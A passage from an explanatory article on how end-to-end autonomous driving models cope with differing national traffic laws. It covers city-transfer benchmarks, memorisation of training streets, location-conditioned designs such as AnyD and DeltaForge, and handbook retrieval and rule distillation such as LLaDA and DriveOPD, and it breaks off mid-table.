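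They also found a version that performed almost as well after the move. It used a small I-JEPA encoder first trained on unlabelled nuScenes images in a wide format. When trained to drive in Boston, it had a path error of 0.79 metres there and 0.95 in Singapore, where its collision rate was also lower. There are reasons to doubt that this solves the whole problem. Because nuScenes contains both cities, the encoder's training had probably included images of Singapore's streets, although not how people drove on them. With square images, the same method's path error still rose more than sixfold after the move. The wide-format version trained to drive in Singapore had an error of 2.50 metres there, much worse than the 0.95 metres of the version trained in Boston.

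The bottom row of the table matters more for a company with data from many countries. A single network trained on both cities had a path error of 0.69 metres across the two, close to the specialised models' results, and the lowest collision rate in the table. The researchers describe no separate input naming the city. The formula predicts this result for a difference that is plain in almost every image, because when the scene reveals the country, P(*j* | *s*) is close to 1 for the right one and the two sets of examples hardly interfere.

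Naeinian and colleagues ran a second test on NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates planned paths in recorded scenes from Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. It scores each path from 0 to 100. A path that causes a collision or leaves the road can score zero, and other paths earn points for progress, distance from other vehicles and comfort. They trained a planner called TransFuser in one city at a time and tested it in the other three. With a standard encoder, the Boston model averaged 56.8 and the Singapore model 48.9. Singapore also had the least training data, under 6 hours compared with 12 for Boston, so the switch from left-side to right-side driving is only one possible cause of the lower score. The Las Vegas model had 73 hours of data and still scored lower than the Boston model. Each average covers a different set of test cities, but the result fits Jaiswal's finding that more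 data from one area is a poor substitute for variety.

### Streets that the model has seen before

Test drives in the home city often pass along streets that also appear in the training data, which further weakens the comparison with foreign cities. A model could score well on those streets by remembering them. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in the first version of NAVSIM lie within 4 metres of a training scene.

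To measure the effect, they divided the NAVSIM recordings again so that the training and test areas hardly overlapped, while all four cities still appeared in both. They trained each model once on the original division and once on the new one, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that were in neither training set. The original training set often included recordings of the same places at other times, but the new one rarely did.

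All three models with sensors scored lower without this advantage. DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and lidar, fell from 87.5 to 81.4. Latent TransFuser, which uses only cameras, fell from 81.0 to 77.2, and DrivoR, one of the highest-scoring models on the benchmark, fell from 93.2 to 89.7. A fourth model, which received only the car's own motion and so could not recognise a place, lost 1.5 points. For DiffusionDrive, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed within 5 metres in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. The original training set had improved the models' driving in the places it covered, but not in general.

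The models' internal maps are evidence of the same cause. DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser also output a map of the road around the car, using only sensor data from the current moment. After training on the original division, DiffusionDrive mapped road hidden from every camera almost as accurately as visible road, which was possible only if it had memorized the place.

Memory of this kind could also make a model appear to have learned a law when it has not. A model that has learned from many drives through one London junction may wait at the red light because the recorded drivers waited there, and it may not have connected left-hand traffic with a ban on turning on red. At a London junction absent from the recordings, the mixture formula applies again, with whatever cues the scene offers. Poh and colleagues did not test traffic rules, so this remains a conjecture, but it gives a reason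 to test compliance on streets outside the training data.

They also trained DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on the original set without any scenes from Pittsburgh. Both lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one in the other cities, while the model without sensors lost 3.3 in Pittsburgh. Traffic keeps right in Pittsburgh, as in Boston and Las Vegas, and the road signs are largely the same. A model can therefore perform much worse in a new city even within the same country.

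Löwens, Funke and Condurache also removed Pittsburgh from the training data, but found no drop in DrivoR's performance on a newer version of the benchmark, in which computer graphics recreate part of each scene from positions the recorded car never occupied. They considered memory of places an unlikely explanation for good driving scores. Poh and colleagues ran their Pittsburgh test with other models and on recorded scenes only, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. It is still unclear how much memory helps once a car leaves the exact path of the earlier drives.

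The overlap also affects the figures for Boston and Singapore. Poh and colleagues cite earlier work that found an overlap of about 85% in the standard division of nuScenes, the dataset that Naeinian and colleagues used. On a division without overlap, a planner called SparseDrive had a path error of 0.76 metres instead of 0.61, and its collision rate rose from 0.08% to 0.79%. If LAW's Boston results worsened in the same proportions on unfamiliar streets there, the move to Singapore would multiply its path error by about eight instead of ten, and its collision rate by about two instead of nineteen. These are rough guesses because SparseDrive is a different model, but they suggest that much of the increase in collisions may come from new streets, while most of the increase in path error comes from the new city.

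### How these findings fit together

The benchmark results and Wayve's reports are more consistent than they first appear. The fortyfold improvement implies that Wayve's model also did badly when it moved from British to American roads without new data. Its later models most closely resemble LAW trained on both Boston and Singapore, which did well in both cities. Wayve then drove mostly in new cities within countries that its data already covered. The closest benchmark comparison is Pittsburgh, where the models without local data lost 11 points but still scored 75 and 69. A car with a similar loss could complete a supervised tour, with the safety driver handling the extra mistakes.

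The mixture formula also explains how foreign recordings can improve a model even if it would learn the wrong rule from some of them. When drivers in every jurisdiction act alike, P(*a* | *s*, *j*) is the same for every *j*, so the model doesn't need to identify the country. Recordings from anywhere can then help it learn skills such as keeping a safe distance or following a bend. When drivers act differently, foreign recordings help only if the scene or another input shows which country's examples apply. Most driving consists of the shared skills, so the model's average performance can improve while it gets worse at one local rule.

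None of the published scores would show this. The NAVSIM score in both studies has no term for stopping at a red light, and a plan that used the wrong side of an empty road would pass its checks for collisions and for leaving the road. Rare offences barely change the average path error. Suppose an illegal turn on red is possible in one test scene out of 200, and the model makes it every time, ending up 5 metres from where the human driver waited. If its error in every other scene is 0.60 metres, the average rises only to 0.62.

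## Telling the model which country it is in

When drivers in two countries act differently in scenes that look alike, a developer can give the network the country as a second input. The network can then learn P(*a* | *s*, *j*), the rate at which drivers in jurisdiction *j* take action *a* in scene *s*, instead of the average across all jurisdictions. A jurisdiction-conditioned policy is a single driving policy that receives the jurisdiction or its rules along with the scene, so it can choose different actions for identical scenes in different jurisdictions.

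In the earlier example, a taxi that relied on visual cues made about one illegal turn on red a day. Suppose the taxi also receives its location, its network has learned to rely fully on that location, and the location is wrong at one red light in 1,000. At those lights the taxi turns 80% of the time, as drivers do where the turn is legal. It therefore breaks the law at 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.08% of red lights, or about once in 50 days.

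### How AnyD uses location

*Learning to Drive Anywhere* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) is an early proposal for telling an end-to-end driving model where it is, and it tests the idea with a model called AnyD. Earlier models had used satellite positioning only to choose the next turn on a route. Zhu and colleagues describe training one model on many places without giving it the location as an ill-posed problem. Their examples include turning on red in New York City and the Pittsburgh left.

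AnyD receives one image from a front camera, the car's speed, a route command (left, forward or right) and the name of the city as an index number. It predicts five positions for the car over the next 2.5 seconds, in these steps:

1. An image network turns the picture into 512 channels. Each channel is a grid of 8 by 13 numbers that records where a certain visual pattern appears.
2. The city's index selects one row of a table. The row contains 512 numbers, called the region embedding, which training adjusts along with the rest of the network.
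3. An attention module combines the city with the image. It computes softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *Q* comes from the region embedding, *K* and *V* come from a summary of the image, and *d* is 128.
4. The module has three parallel parts, called heads. Each head produces a weight for every channel and one further number that sets how much the head counts. Their weighted sum gives a single weight per channel.
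5. AnyD multiplies each channel by its weight, so a pattern can count for more in Singapore than in Boston.
6. A planner turns the reweighted channels and the speed into a path for each route command, and the car follows the path for the current command.

The location module is small. It adds about 0.1 million parameters to a planner of 24.1 million.

Training minimises a sum of three terms, *L* = *L*₁ + 0.001 *L*₂ + 0.0001 *L*₃. *L*₁ is the usual imitation error. *L*₂ compares the paths AnyD predicts for all the route commands in one scene, and is small when the path for the actual command is the closest to the human driver's. The recordings contain four times as many forward commands as turns, so *L*₂ gives the network more training on turns. *L*₃ is small when scenes from the same city produce similar head weights and scenes from different cities produce different ones. It separates cities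 even when their traffic laws are the same, so AnyD learns every kind of local difference, including those unrelated to law.

### What AnyD gained from location

Zhu and colleagues trained AnyD on about 245,000 samples from three public datasets, covering ten American cities and Singapore. The average path error across the cities was 1.16 metres for their planner without location and 1.05 metres for AnyD. Adding the location module alone reduced the error to 1.09 metres, and the two extra training terms accounted for the rest of the improvement. Appending the region embedding to the image features instead reduced the error only to 1.14 metres. Part of the module's advantage may therefore come from its extra capacity, which a run with shuffled city labels could measure.

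The gains do not match the differences in law. Singapore is the only city in the set where traffic keeps left, but its error fell by just 6%, from 1.10 to 1.03 metres, while Miami's fell by 15%. TCP, an older planner that does not use location, did slightly better in Singapore than AnyD, with an error of 1.01 metres. A possible explanation, based on the mixture formula, is that left-hand traffic is visible in most images, so a label adds little. In the American cities, the label may have helped with typical speeds or road layouts. The label also identified the camera, because each city's recordings came from a single dataset with its own cars.

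New York City is not among the 11 cities, so the experiment did not test the red-light example that motivated it. At red lights in general, AnyD's path error was 0.60 metres, compared with 0.66 without location. At stop signs it was slightly worse, at 0.66 metres compared with 0.63. Path error does not measure whether the car would have stopped. The test scenes also came from the cities that AnyD had trained on, so its scores may partly reflect memorization of particular streets, which Poh and colleagues found in other models.

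Zhu and colleagues also had the model drive a car in the CARLA simulator. They changed one simulated town to left-hand traffic and filled another with faster drivers and pedestrians who stepped into the road. The driving score, which is the share of the route completed multiplied by a penalty for infractions, was 0.50 for AnyD and 0.36 for an older planner that did not use location. But the two models also differed in other ways, and Zhu and colleagues describe the overall success rates as quite low.

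The most direct evidence that the location input changes how the network processes a scene comes from a test that paired the same image with two different embeddings. The module focused on the middle and right of the image with the Boston embedding and shifted to the left with the Singapore embedding. The test compared only attention patterns, so it does not show whether the resulting paths also differed.

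Location also helped when the researchers added a twelfth city, Guangzhou in China, and continued training on the old and new data together, mainly by preserving accuracy in the original cities. The older planner's average error in those cities rose from 1.24 to 1.33 metres, while AnyD's stayed almost the same, at 1.04. In Guangzhou, the errors were close, at 0.87 metres for the older planner and 0.84 for AnyD.

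### Inferring the country from images

Later systems differ in where they get information about the country and how much of the network the countries share. In the simplest design, the developer adds no location input and relies on the network to infer the country from signs, number plates and road markings. All countries then share all the weights, so the developer must retest the model for every country after any retraining.

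General-purpose vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, give some idea of how well a network can recognise a country. In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o named the right country for 75.8% of photographs from around the world, and the open-weight model Qwen-2.5-72B for 65.7%. *Where on Earth* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on a mixture of country questions and harder street-level ones, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 56%. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better. A car also sees many frames, so it has more chances to pass a revealing sign, but a network that receives only the last few seconds of video cannot use a sign from a minute ago.

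A model that recognises which country it is in can still get the rules wrong if it hasn't learned them. Ma and colleagues asked the model InternVL3 about school-warning signs in four countries. It identified all four, using clues such as Japanese text and Indian auto-rickshaws, but it treated the sign as a yellow diamond in every country, which made its answers wrong for Britain, India and China. When they sorted a sample of the model's errors by cause, 84% of those for Japan came from missing knowledge of the local rule, not from misreading the picture or mistaking the country. A location input would not have corrected those errors. Results were much better for familiar countries. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered 97% of the perception questions correctly for the United States and 16% for Japan.

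### Location from satellite positioning and maps

A car can instead look up its satellite position on a map of legal boundaries and pass the network a code for the jurisdiction. The network still uses the same weights in every country. After correcting a boundary on the map, the developer needs to retest only the area around it, whereas retraining the network requires retesting everywhere.

The location code given to the model can be very simple. Earlier versions of the driving model in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, received a flag for left-hand or right-hand traffic, according to *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis*, a set of personal research notes. Wayve's model reportedly receives the country as well. A two-value flag indicates which side of the road to use, but it can't distinguish France from Germany, or New York City from New Jersey.

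A region can also be smaller than a jurisdiction. When Zhu and colleagues used traffic patterns to divide Miami into three areas, including the beach and the city centre, the path error in Miami fell from 1.60 to 1.11 metres. Location can therefore indicate local driving habits as well as law.

Satellite positions are often wrong by several metres, and by more between tall buildings. In the middle of Texas this error doesn't change which law the car selects, but on a street along a city boundary it can make the car select the wrong one. The map may also be out of date. The car can follow the stricter law until its position is certain, except when choosing which side of the road to use. At a border between left-hand and right-hand traffic, such as the one between Hong Kong and mainland China, the driving-side input must change where the lanes cross over, which may not be at the boundary line.

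A location code also can't make up for missing training data. In one test, *ScenePilot-4K* (2026) trains vision-language models only on Chinese data and evaluates them on scenes from Europe, the United States, Japan and Korea. A country code would not help there, because it would have been "China" in every training example. The same is partly true of countries with few recordings. Without the extra training terms, AnyD's average error was 1.22 metres in cities with fewer than 10,000 samples and 0.98 metres in the others. Raising the number of heads from three to five increased the error in the cities with less data to 1.28 metres, possibly because the larger module overfitted their few examples.

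A product may use location without giving it to the driving network. Teslamagz, a fan site, reported a message in Tesla's code warning that features might become unavailable near a country border. *Tesla FSD Now Works Across European Borders* (2026), a blog post by the accessory seller Basenor, reports that Tesla announced in June 2026 that its system could stay on across a European border if both countries had approved it. In both reports, location determines whether the system may run, but neither shows that it changes how the car drives after the crossing.

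### One shared network with small regional components

A third design shares most of the network across regions and adds a small set of weights for each one. In *DeltaForge*, Wang, Poorsartep and Esfandiari (2026) built such a system on Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA's driving model with about 10 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned a copy of the model for each of five domains, which were city driving in China, city driving in Japan, trucks on European motorways, and two kinds of off-road driving. The sixth domain was the one the base model already covered, mostly driving in the United States and Europe.

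They then compared the changes that fine-tuning had made to the weights and extracted the directions that the copies had in common. In each factorised layer, the weights for domain *i* are approximately

*W*ᵢ = *W*₀ + *U* *C*ᵢ *V*ᵀ

*W*₀ contains the base model's weights, and all domains share *U* and *V*. Only the core *C*ᵢ, a 256-by-256 table of numbers, is specific to each domain. One domain's cores have 42 million parameters in total, about 0.3% of the base model.

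The table gives the average distance in metres, over five seconds, between the human driver's path and the closest of six paths the model proposed.

| Method | City driving, China | City driving, Japan | Mean of six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 2.18 | 4.43 | 2.96 |
| Separate models | 1.04 | 1.68 | 0.98 |
| One model trained on all the data | 1.25 | 1.77 | 1.11 |
| DeltaForge, one core at a time | 1.02 | 1.71 | 1.02 |

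DeltaForge came close to the separate models, while a single model trained on all the data did worse, particularly in China. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of country, because trucks and off-road vehicles differ from city cars in more than their location. The measure is also a poor test of whether a model follows the law. In a country that forbids turning on red, a model would get full credit even if five of its six proposed paths made the turn and only one waited.

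DeltaForge receives no domain label. Two small router networks choose the cores, one for interpreting the scene and one for planning the motion. The first router, which uses the image and the car's recent movement, picked the matching core for 97% of clips. The domains also differ in vehicle and camera, so this does not show that the router can recognise a country. With the wrong core, the car could apply habits from Chinese right-hand traffic on a street in Japan. Blending cores carries a similar risk, since an average of two countries' driving may be legal in neither. When the routers mixed two cores instead of selecting one, the error in China rose from 1.02 to 1.18 metres, although it fell in the base domain. In a product, the developer could reduce both risks by using the car's position to select a single core.

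The amount of retesting depends on which weights the developer freezes. When Wang and colleagues added underground parking as a seventh domain, they retrained the routers and adjusted all the cores, and the errors in the six existing domains changed by 1.5% on average. A small average can hide a larger change at one type of junction, so those domains would need retesting. If the developer froze everything except the new core and chose cores by country, cars in the old countries would run the same weights as before, which an inspector could confirm by comparing files. An update to the shared weights would still require tests in every country.

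### Separate regional versions

The last design gives each region its own complete network, usually fine-tuned from a common starting point. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes this kind of fine-tuning on new local recordings as current practice, and calls it slow and expensive. Fine-tuning does improve local driving. *RoCA* (2025) tested the planner SparseDrive, trained in Boston, on turns in Singapore. Fine-tuning it there cut its path error from 1.06 to 0.79 metres and its collision rate from 0.28% to 0.20%.

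A network's training before fine-tuning also affects how well it adapts. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) compares four ways of adapting an American steering network to left-hand traffic. Training only on mirrored American images led the network to misinterpret the road. The best method was to train on the mirrored images first and then fine-tune on local ones, which gave a squared error 16% lower than fine-tuning the original American network directly.

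With separate versions, if Germany changes a rule, the developer can retrain and retest the German version without touching the Japanese one. But the developer must train and test a general improvement, such as better braking for cyclists, separately for each version. Small markets may get it last, and their versions have few local examples of rare events. Fine-tuning can also erase older abilities. In the DeltaForge experiments, it lowered one model's score on a test of general driving questions by more than 25 points. At a border, the car must load another network at the right moment, or it will keep driving by the previous country's habits.

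### What "one model" means in a product

Tesla sells driver assistance in the United States and Europe, and until October 2026 it used the name Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in both. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026. It explained that cars in Europe use different software versions from cars in the United States, and described the American version as "NOT comparable" to the European one. For its assessment, RDW analysed data from vehicles driven in Europe and collected its own, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*.

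RDW's statement does not specify which parts of the software differ. newmobility.news' *Tesla’s FSD lands in Europe via the Netherlands* (2026) reports "a different software stack", which suggests a separately built product. The fan site Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD conquers Amsterdam streets and turbo roundabouts* quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, as calling the European release "basically v14.3", the North American version at the time. These accounts could both be true if the two releases contain similar networks but differ in the surrounding code, which monitors the driver, limits features and displays warnings. They could also both be true if Tesla fine-tuned the networks separately.

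Some differences clearly lie outside the driving network. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla renamed the European product Tesla Assisted Driving and kept the old name in the United States. *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that RDW approved new constraints for Europe in November, including a requirement to keep hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres per hour. RDW still had to assess the new name and tighter speed settings, and it found no harm to the car's driving and left the existing approval in place, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (IT之家, 2026).

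A company that advertises one model for every country could mean that it trains the same network design separately for each market, uses the same weights with different settings, or installs an identical release in every car. The more the versions differ, the less well test results from one country apply to another. The company could make its claim easier to check by publishing which weights, location inputs and settings each country's cars use.

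If a network receives its location as an input, the same weights compute one policy when the input is set to the Netherlands and another when it is set to Texas. A test in Amsterdam uses only the Dutch setting, so it cannot show whether the same network would stop before turning right on red in Houston.

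## Teaching the model local rules from text

A network that receives its location as an input still learns each country's rules from recordings, which may contain few or no examples of a particular rule. Governments also publish the rules as text. People who読 a driving handbook can follow rules they have never seen in practice, such as opening a corridor for an ambulance on a German motorway. If a driving model could use the same text, its developer could prepare it for rare situations in a new country without recording them first. A language model can look up the relevant rule during the drive, or training on the text can store the rule in the network's weights.

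### Looking up the handbook during the drive

LLaDA (Large Language Driving Assistant), which Li and colleagues presented in 2024, is an early lookup system. It starts from a plan in words, such as "turn right", which can come from a human driver or from planning software. It also receives the local driver's handbook, a description of the scene and a note of anything unexpected, such as another driver honking. The system then works in these steps:

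1. GPT-4, a large language model from OpenAI, picks one or two keywords that fit the plan, the place and the unexpected event.
2. A text search finds the handbook paragraphs that contain those keywords.
3. GPT-4 reads these paragraphs together with the original plan and writes a new plan.
4. A separate planner turns the new plan into a path.

For example, a car in New York City plans to turn right at a red light, and another driver honks. LLaDA finds the city's ban on such turns and revises the plan so that the car waits for green. The system needs no retraining, so moving it to another city requires only a different handbook.

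Li and colleagues asked 24 people, three quarters of them from the United States, to judge LLaDA's instructions in eight cases, and gave them the relevant local law for each. Participants said that the instruction strictly followed the law in 70% of their answers and rated it very or extremely useful in 83%. So some participants found an instruction very useful without thinking that it strictly followed the law.

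In one published example, LLaDA generated an instruction to move right for a car on a German motorway with an emergency vehicle behind it. This is the American rule, and it is wrong for a car in the left lane in Germany. The plan in the example was only to drive straight on the highway and didn't specify a lane.

The researchers also tested LLaDA with GPT-Driver, a planner that writes its path as text. They trained GPT-Driver on recordings from Singapore and tested it on ones from Boston. LLaDA's guidance reduced the average path error from 0.63 to 0.62 metres and the collision rate from 0.58% to 0.56%. These differences are too small to show much. GPT-Driver already did well in Boston without the handbook, and rare offences barely change the average path error. Li and colleagues say that LLaDA is too slow to control a car and depends heavily on the quality of the scene description.

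In *Driving with Regulation*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a lookup system that searches by meaning instead of by keyword, first choosing paragraphs and then the most relevant sentences within them. For Boston, the searchable texts included city traffic rules, Massachusetts law, the state driver's manual, twelve court cases and ten driving customs. The model GPT-4o describes the camera images and judges whether each possible action is compliant, meaning it breaks no binding rule, and whether it is safe, meaning it also follows the manual's advice.

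The researchers wrote 30 scenarios with 76 possible actions. GPT-4o judged 82% of the actions correctly from memory and all of them with the documents. From memory, it missed some exceptions. It rejected a left turn on red from a one-way street onto another one-way street, which Massachusetts allows, and passing a stopped school bus on a divided road, which the state manual permits. The perfect score is probably an upper limit, because the researchers found their scenarios by reading the city's rules and the driving manual, so the documents were likely to contain the answers. The system was right on 32 of 35 real scenes that the researchers selected for their relevance to traffic rules.

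Cai and colleagues then replaced the Boston documents with Singapore's, and the system judged a right turn on red to be illegal. This directly demonstrates changing jurisdiction by changing the text, but only in one easy scene. A right turn in Singapore crosses the oncoming lane, so GPT-4o might have rejected it without any documents.

Cai and colleagues also ran the system in a car on the campus of the University of California, Los Angeles, while a human drove. A decision took 2 seconds on average with a full explanation and 0.67 seconds with only a verdict and the rule numbers. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels 28 metres in 2 seconds and 9 metres in 0.67 seconds. They consider this fast enough to decide whether to turn or change lanes, but they leave steering and braking to faster software.

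### GeoDrive-Bench

In both lookup systems, someone has to select the right country's documents. Ma and colleagues published GeoDrive-Bench in June 2026 to test whether vision-language models can apply local rules without a country label. Its 5,053 multiple-choice questions are about scenes from six public driving datasets, one each for China, India, Japan, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

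The researchers wanted scenes that look similar but call for different actions. They first listed what each country's rules require in 13 kinds of situation. An object detector then searched the recordings for relevant objects, such as traffic lights and pedestrian crossings, and a large vision-language model discarded images that did not fit any situation on the list. This model had access to the country's name and rules because it was being used to find scenes, not being tested.

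The same model recorded the road layout, signals and other road users in each scene. The researchers used these records and the national rules to generate questions whose wrong options would often be right in another country. For example, the options for the sign that warns of a school ahead are a fluorescent yellow-green pentagon, a red-bordered triangle, a yellow triangle and a yellow diamond. The pentagon is correct in the United States and the red-bordered triangle in Singapore.

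A further filter removed questions that common sense could answer. For each question, a model applied the equivalent rule from each of the other five countries to the same image and wording. The question stayed only if at least one of those rules changed the correct answer. This filter and basic quality checks reduced about 17,000 candidates to 5,873. The researchers then refined instructions for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 until it agreed with human experts on 91% of a sample, and used it to check the answers. It marked 11% of them as wrong, most often because of a misread traffic signal. People reviewed the doubtful cases, but at this level of agreement some errors probably remain.

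The questions fall into four types. Perception questions cover what a scene contains or what a sign means, prediction questions cover what other road users will do, and planning questions cover what the car should do. Region questions cover national rules that the image may not show. Some are about the colour of number plates, which can help a model identify the country but has little to do with driving lawfully.

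Ma and colleagues tested seven openly available models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The best, InternVL3-8B, answered 61.0% of the questions correctly, but accuracy varied widely between countries. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did well on the American perception questions but scored only 16.4% on the Japanese ones. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the model was consistently choosing wrong answers, many of which would be right in another country. All seven models scored below 50% on these Japanese questions.

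Asking the models to reason in steps (name the country, recall its rule, describe the image, then answer) did not help. Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score fell from 58.8% to 50.5%, and its score on British planning questions fell from 63% to 36%. A model that recalls the wrong rule can reason correctly from it and still reach the wrong answer.

### Right, irrelevant and excess rules

The researchers then added the relevant handbook section to each question, with the country's name removed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Japanese perception questions rose from 16.4% to 82.4%, and InternVL3-8B's from 17.6% to 95.8%. The models could evidently detect the Japanese stop sign but could not interpret its shape without the text. But the extra text lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on Indian planning questions from 76% to 54%, and on Chinese perception questions from 75% to 65%.

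In another test, the researchers replaced the relevant section with an irrelevant one from the same country's handbook, or supplied the whole handbook. The table gives the percentage of all questions answered correctly. The last two columns combine the published scores for the four question types.

| Model | No rule, immediate answer | No rule, with reasoning | Relevant rule | Irrelevant rule | Whole handbook |
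|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 58.8 | 50.5 | 77.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | 61.0 | 57.4 | 77.2 | 57.0 | 77.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | 60.1 | 58.5 | 72.2 | 57.3 | 73.3 |

When the models were given an irrelevant rule instead of the right one, their scores dropped to about what they had been with no rule, though Qwen3-VL-8B still scored better than that when it reasoned. Ma and colleagues conclude from the drop that the models rely on whatever text they receive without checking whether it fits the scene. The table supports a milder conclusion, that the models lost the benefit of the right text but the wrong text did little further harm overall.

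A car with the wrong location would face a harder test because it would receive another country's rule for the same situation. That rule would seem relevant but might require the opposite action. The researchers used such rules to filter their questions but did not report how the models responded to them.

Giving the model the whole handbook helped as much as giving it the single section for two of the models, but Qwen3-VL-8B lost most of the gain with the whole handbook. A developer can therefore skip the search step for some models, although real traffic codes are much longer than the 20 short sections in these handbooks.

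The models also did surprisingly well without the image. InternVL3-8B scored 48.5% with neither the image nor the rule, 61.0% with only the image, and 65.5% with only the rule. Models can often answer correctly by choosing a cautious option such as slowing down or giving way, and the wording of a rule can point to one of the options. A high score therefore only partly measures how well a model understands the road.

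### Training the rules into the weights

DriveOPD, the training method that Ma and colleagues propose, aims to make the handbook unnecessary after training. It uses two copies of one model. The teacher sees the handbook and the student does not, and training makes the student answer as the teacher would. The quantity to minimise is

*L* = E[ KL( π(· | *x*, *q*, *r*) ‖ π(· | *x*, *q*) ) ]

Here *x* is the image, *q* the question and *r* the country's rules. The π(·) on the left is the teacher's set of probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the one on the right is the student's. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. E is the average over all questions.

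For each question, the student writes an answer from the image alone. The teacher, which is given the handbook, then computes its own probabilities at every token of that answer. Training adjusts only the student's weights, to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The handbook refers to every country as "this country", so the student has to connect the rules to what is visible in the image rather than to a country's name.

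Suppose a scene contains a Japanese stop sign. The teacher assigns 90% probability to "stop" and 10% to "give way", while the student assigns 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or about 1.15. If training moves the student to 85% and 15%, the divergence falls to about 0.01. The calculation does not use the correct answer, so the student learns the teacher's mistake if the teacher misreads the handbook.

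DriveOPD raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's overall score from 57.9% to 75.7% and InternVL3-8B's from 61.0% to 77.3%, with no rules supplied during the test. The standard deviation of scores across countries fell from 12.0 to 4.5 points for the first model and from 10.9 to 4.9 for the second. Supplying the relevant rule to the untrained models reduced the deviation slightly more, to 3.5 and 4.0 points.

Japanese perception questions account for about 8 of the 18 points that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained overall. Its score on them rose from 16.4% to 97.2%, and they make up about a tenth of the benchmark, judging by the published percentages. Most of the Japanese questions concern road signs, so a few facts about signs may explain much of the improvement. On Japanese region questions, its score rose only from 26.7% to 28.1%, barely better than guessing.

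A more serious limitation is that the researchers tested DriveOPD on the same 5,053 questions they had used to train it. They point out that the training never used the correct answers. But the student had already practised on each image and question with a teacher that had the rules, so its score does not show how it would do on a new street or question. Poh and colleagues found that driving models did better on streets from their training data, and DriveOPD may have the same advantage. A fair test would hold back some scenes from training, and ideally all the scenes for some rules, to see whether the model had learned the rule or only the examples.

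The study also left out the larger commercial models, whose weights the researchers could not inspect or retrain. Those models may have already learned more traffic law. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, 2025), GPT-4o answered 92% of questions about American traffic rules correctly when it could consult the handbooks.

Wei and colleagues based their 26,000 text questions on the official handbooks of all 50 states and Washington, D.C. The small open model Llama-3.1-8B scored 56% when it reasoned from memory, 61% when it also received handbook passages, and 88% after fine-tuning on similar questions, still with the passages. Fine-tuning thus improved this model's accuracy far more than the passages did, but the published comparison omits the fine-tuned model's accuracy without them. The fine-tuned model still had trouble with numbers, correctly answering only 73%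 of questions about speed and distance limits, compared with 92% of those about right of way and lane choice at junctions. Even with the handbooks, GPT-4o scored 77% on the speed and distance questions.

Wei and colleagues provide some evidence on whether learning to answer multiple-choice questions helps a model drive. They trained two vision-language models on their questions, then had them plan paths in nuScenes scenes without any training on that task. The average path error fell from 3.06 to 2.71 metres for one model and from 2.98 to 2.91 metres for the other. Learning the rules may have helped a little, but these errors are still about four times those of LAW, a planner that Naeinian and colleagues trained on driving data from both nuScenes cities.

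Developers can also train rules into a model's actions instead of its answers. Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, first trained a model to imitate expert driving and then refined it by reinforcement learning. A program predicted the consequences of each possible action and compared them with traffic rules written in formal logic. The reward was higher for actions that obeyed the rules and lower for those that departed from the expert's. On recorded data from the CARLA simulator, the refined model followed the rules more often than the imitation model and predicted the expert's actions more accurately. The model did not drive in this test. A second country would need its own set of formal rules.

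### From statutes to driving requirements

Handbooks simplify the law. The statutes are harder to apply, because one paragraph may cover several situations and one manoeuvre may depend on several provisions. Whether a left turn is legal, for example, can depend on the signal, the signs, the road markings and the rules on priority. *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, April 2026) presents a method for turning Chinese statutes into instructions for a particular scene.

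The researchers divided four national traffic laws and one national standard into 310 provisions, each describing one situation. They built a tree of 227 categories for describing traffic scenes, with branches such as road, intersection and T-intersection. The language model Qwen3-8B tags each provision with the categories that describe when it applies, answering yes or no for every category. For each category, the researchers trained a string of 20 artificial tokens, called an anchor, that helps the model recognise that category in legal text.

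During a drive, the car describes the current scene with the same tags. The system retrieves a provision if all of the provision's tags are among the scene's tags or the broader categories above them. A provision tagged "work zone" and "two lanes" would be retrieved on a two-lane road with a work zone, whatever the weather. If the cameras missed the cones, the scene would lack the "work zone" tag and the system would not retrieve the provision. Qwen3-8B then sorts the retrieved provisions into what the car must do and what it must not do.

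Jian and colleagues first tested how well the system assigned tags to provisions. They used the F1 score, which is high only if the system finds most of the correct tags and adds few wrong ones. Their method scored 0.80, compared with 0.51 for ordinary retrieval of reference text and 0.30 for the unaided model. A version of the model fine-tuned on tagged provisions scored 0.44. It was usually right when it assigned a tag, but it missed most of the correct tags.

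They then tested the instructions themselves on 5,897 Chinese traffic scenarios, which contained 896 distinct combinations of tags. They measured how many words the system's instructions shared with ones they had written by hand.

| Method | Word overlap, duties | Word overlap, prohibitions |
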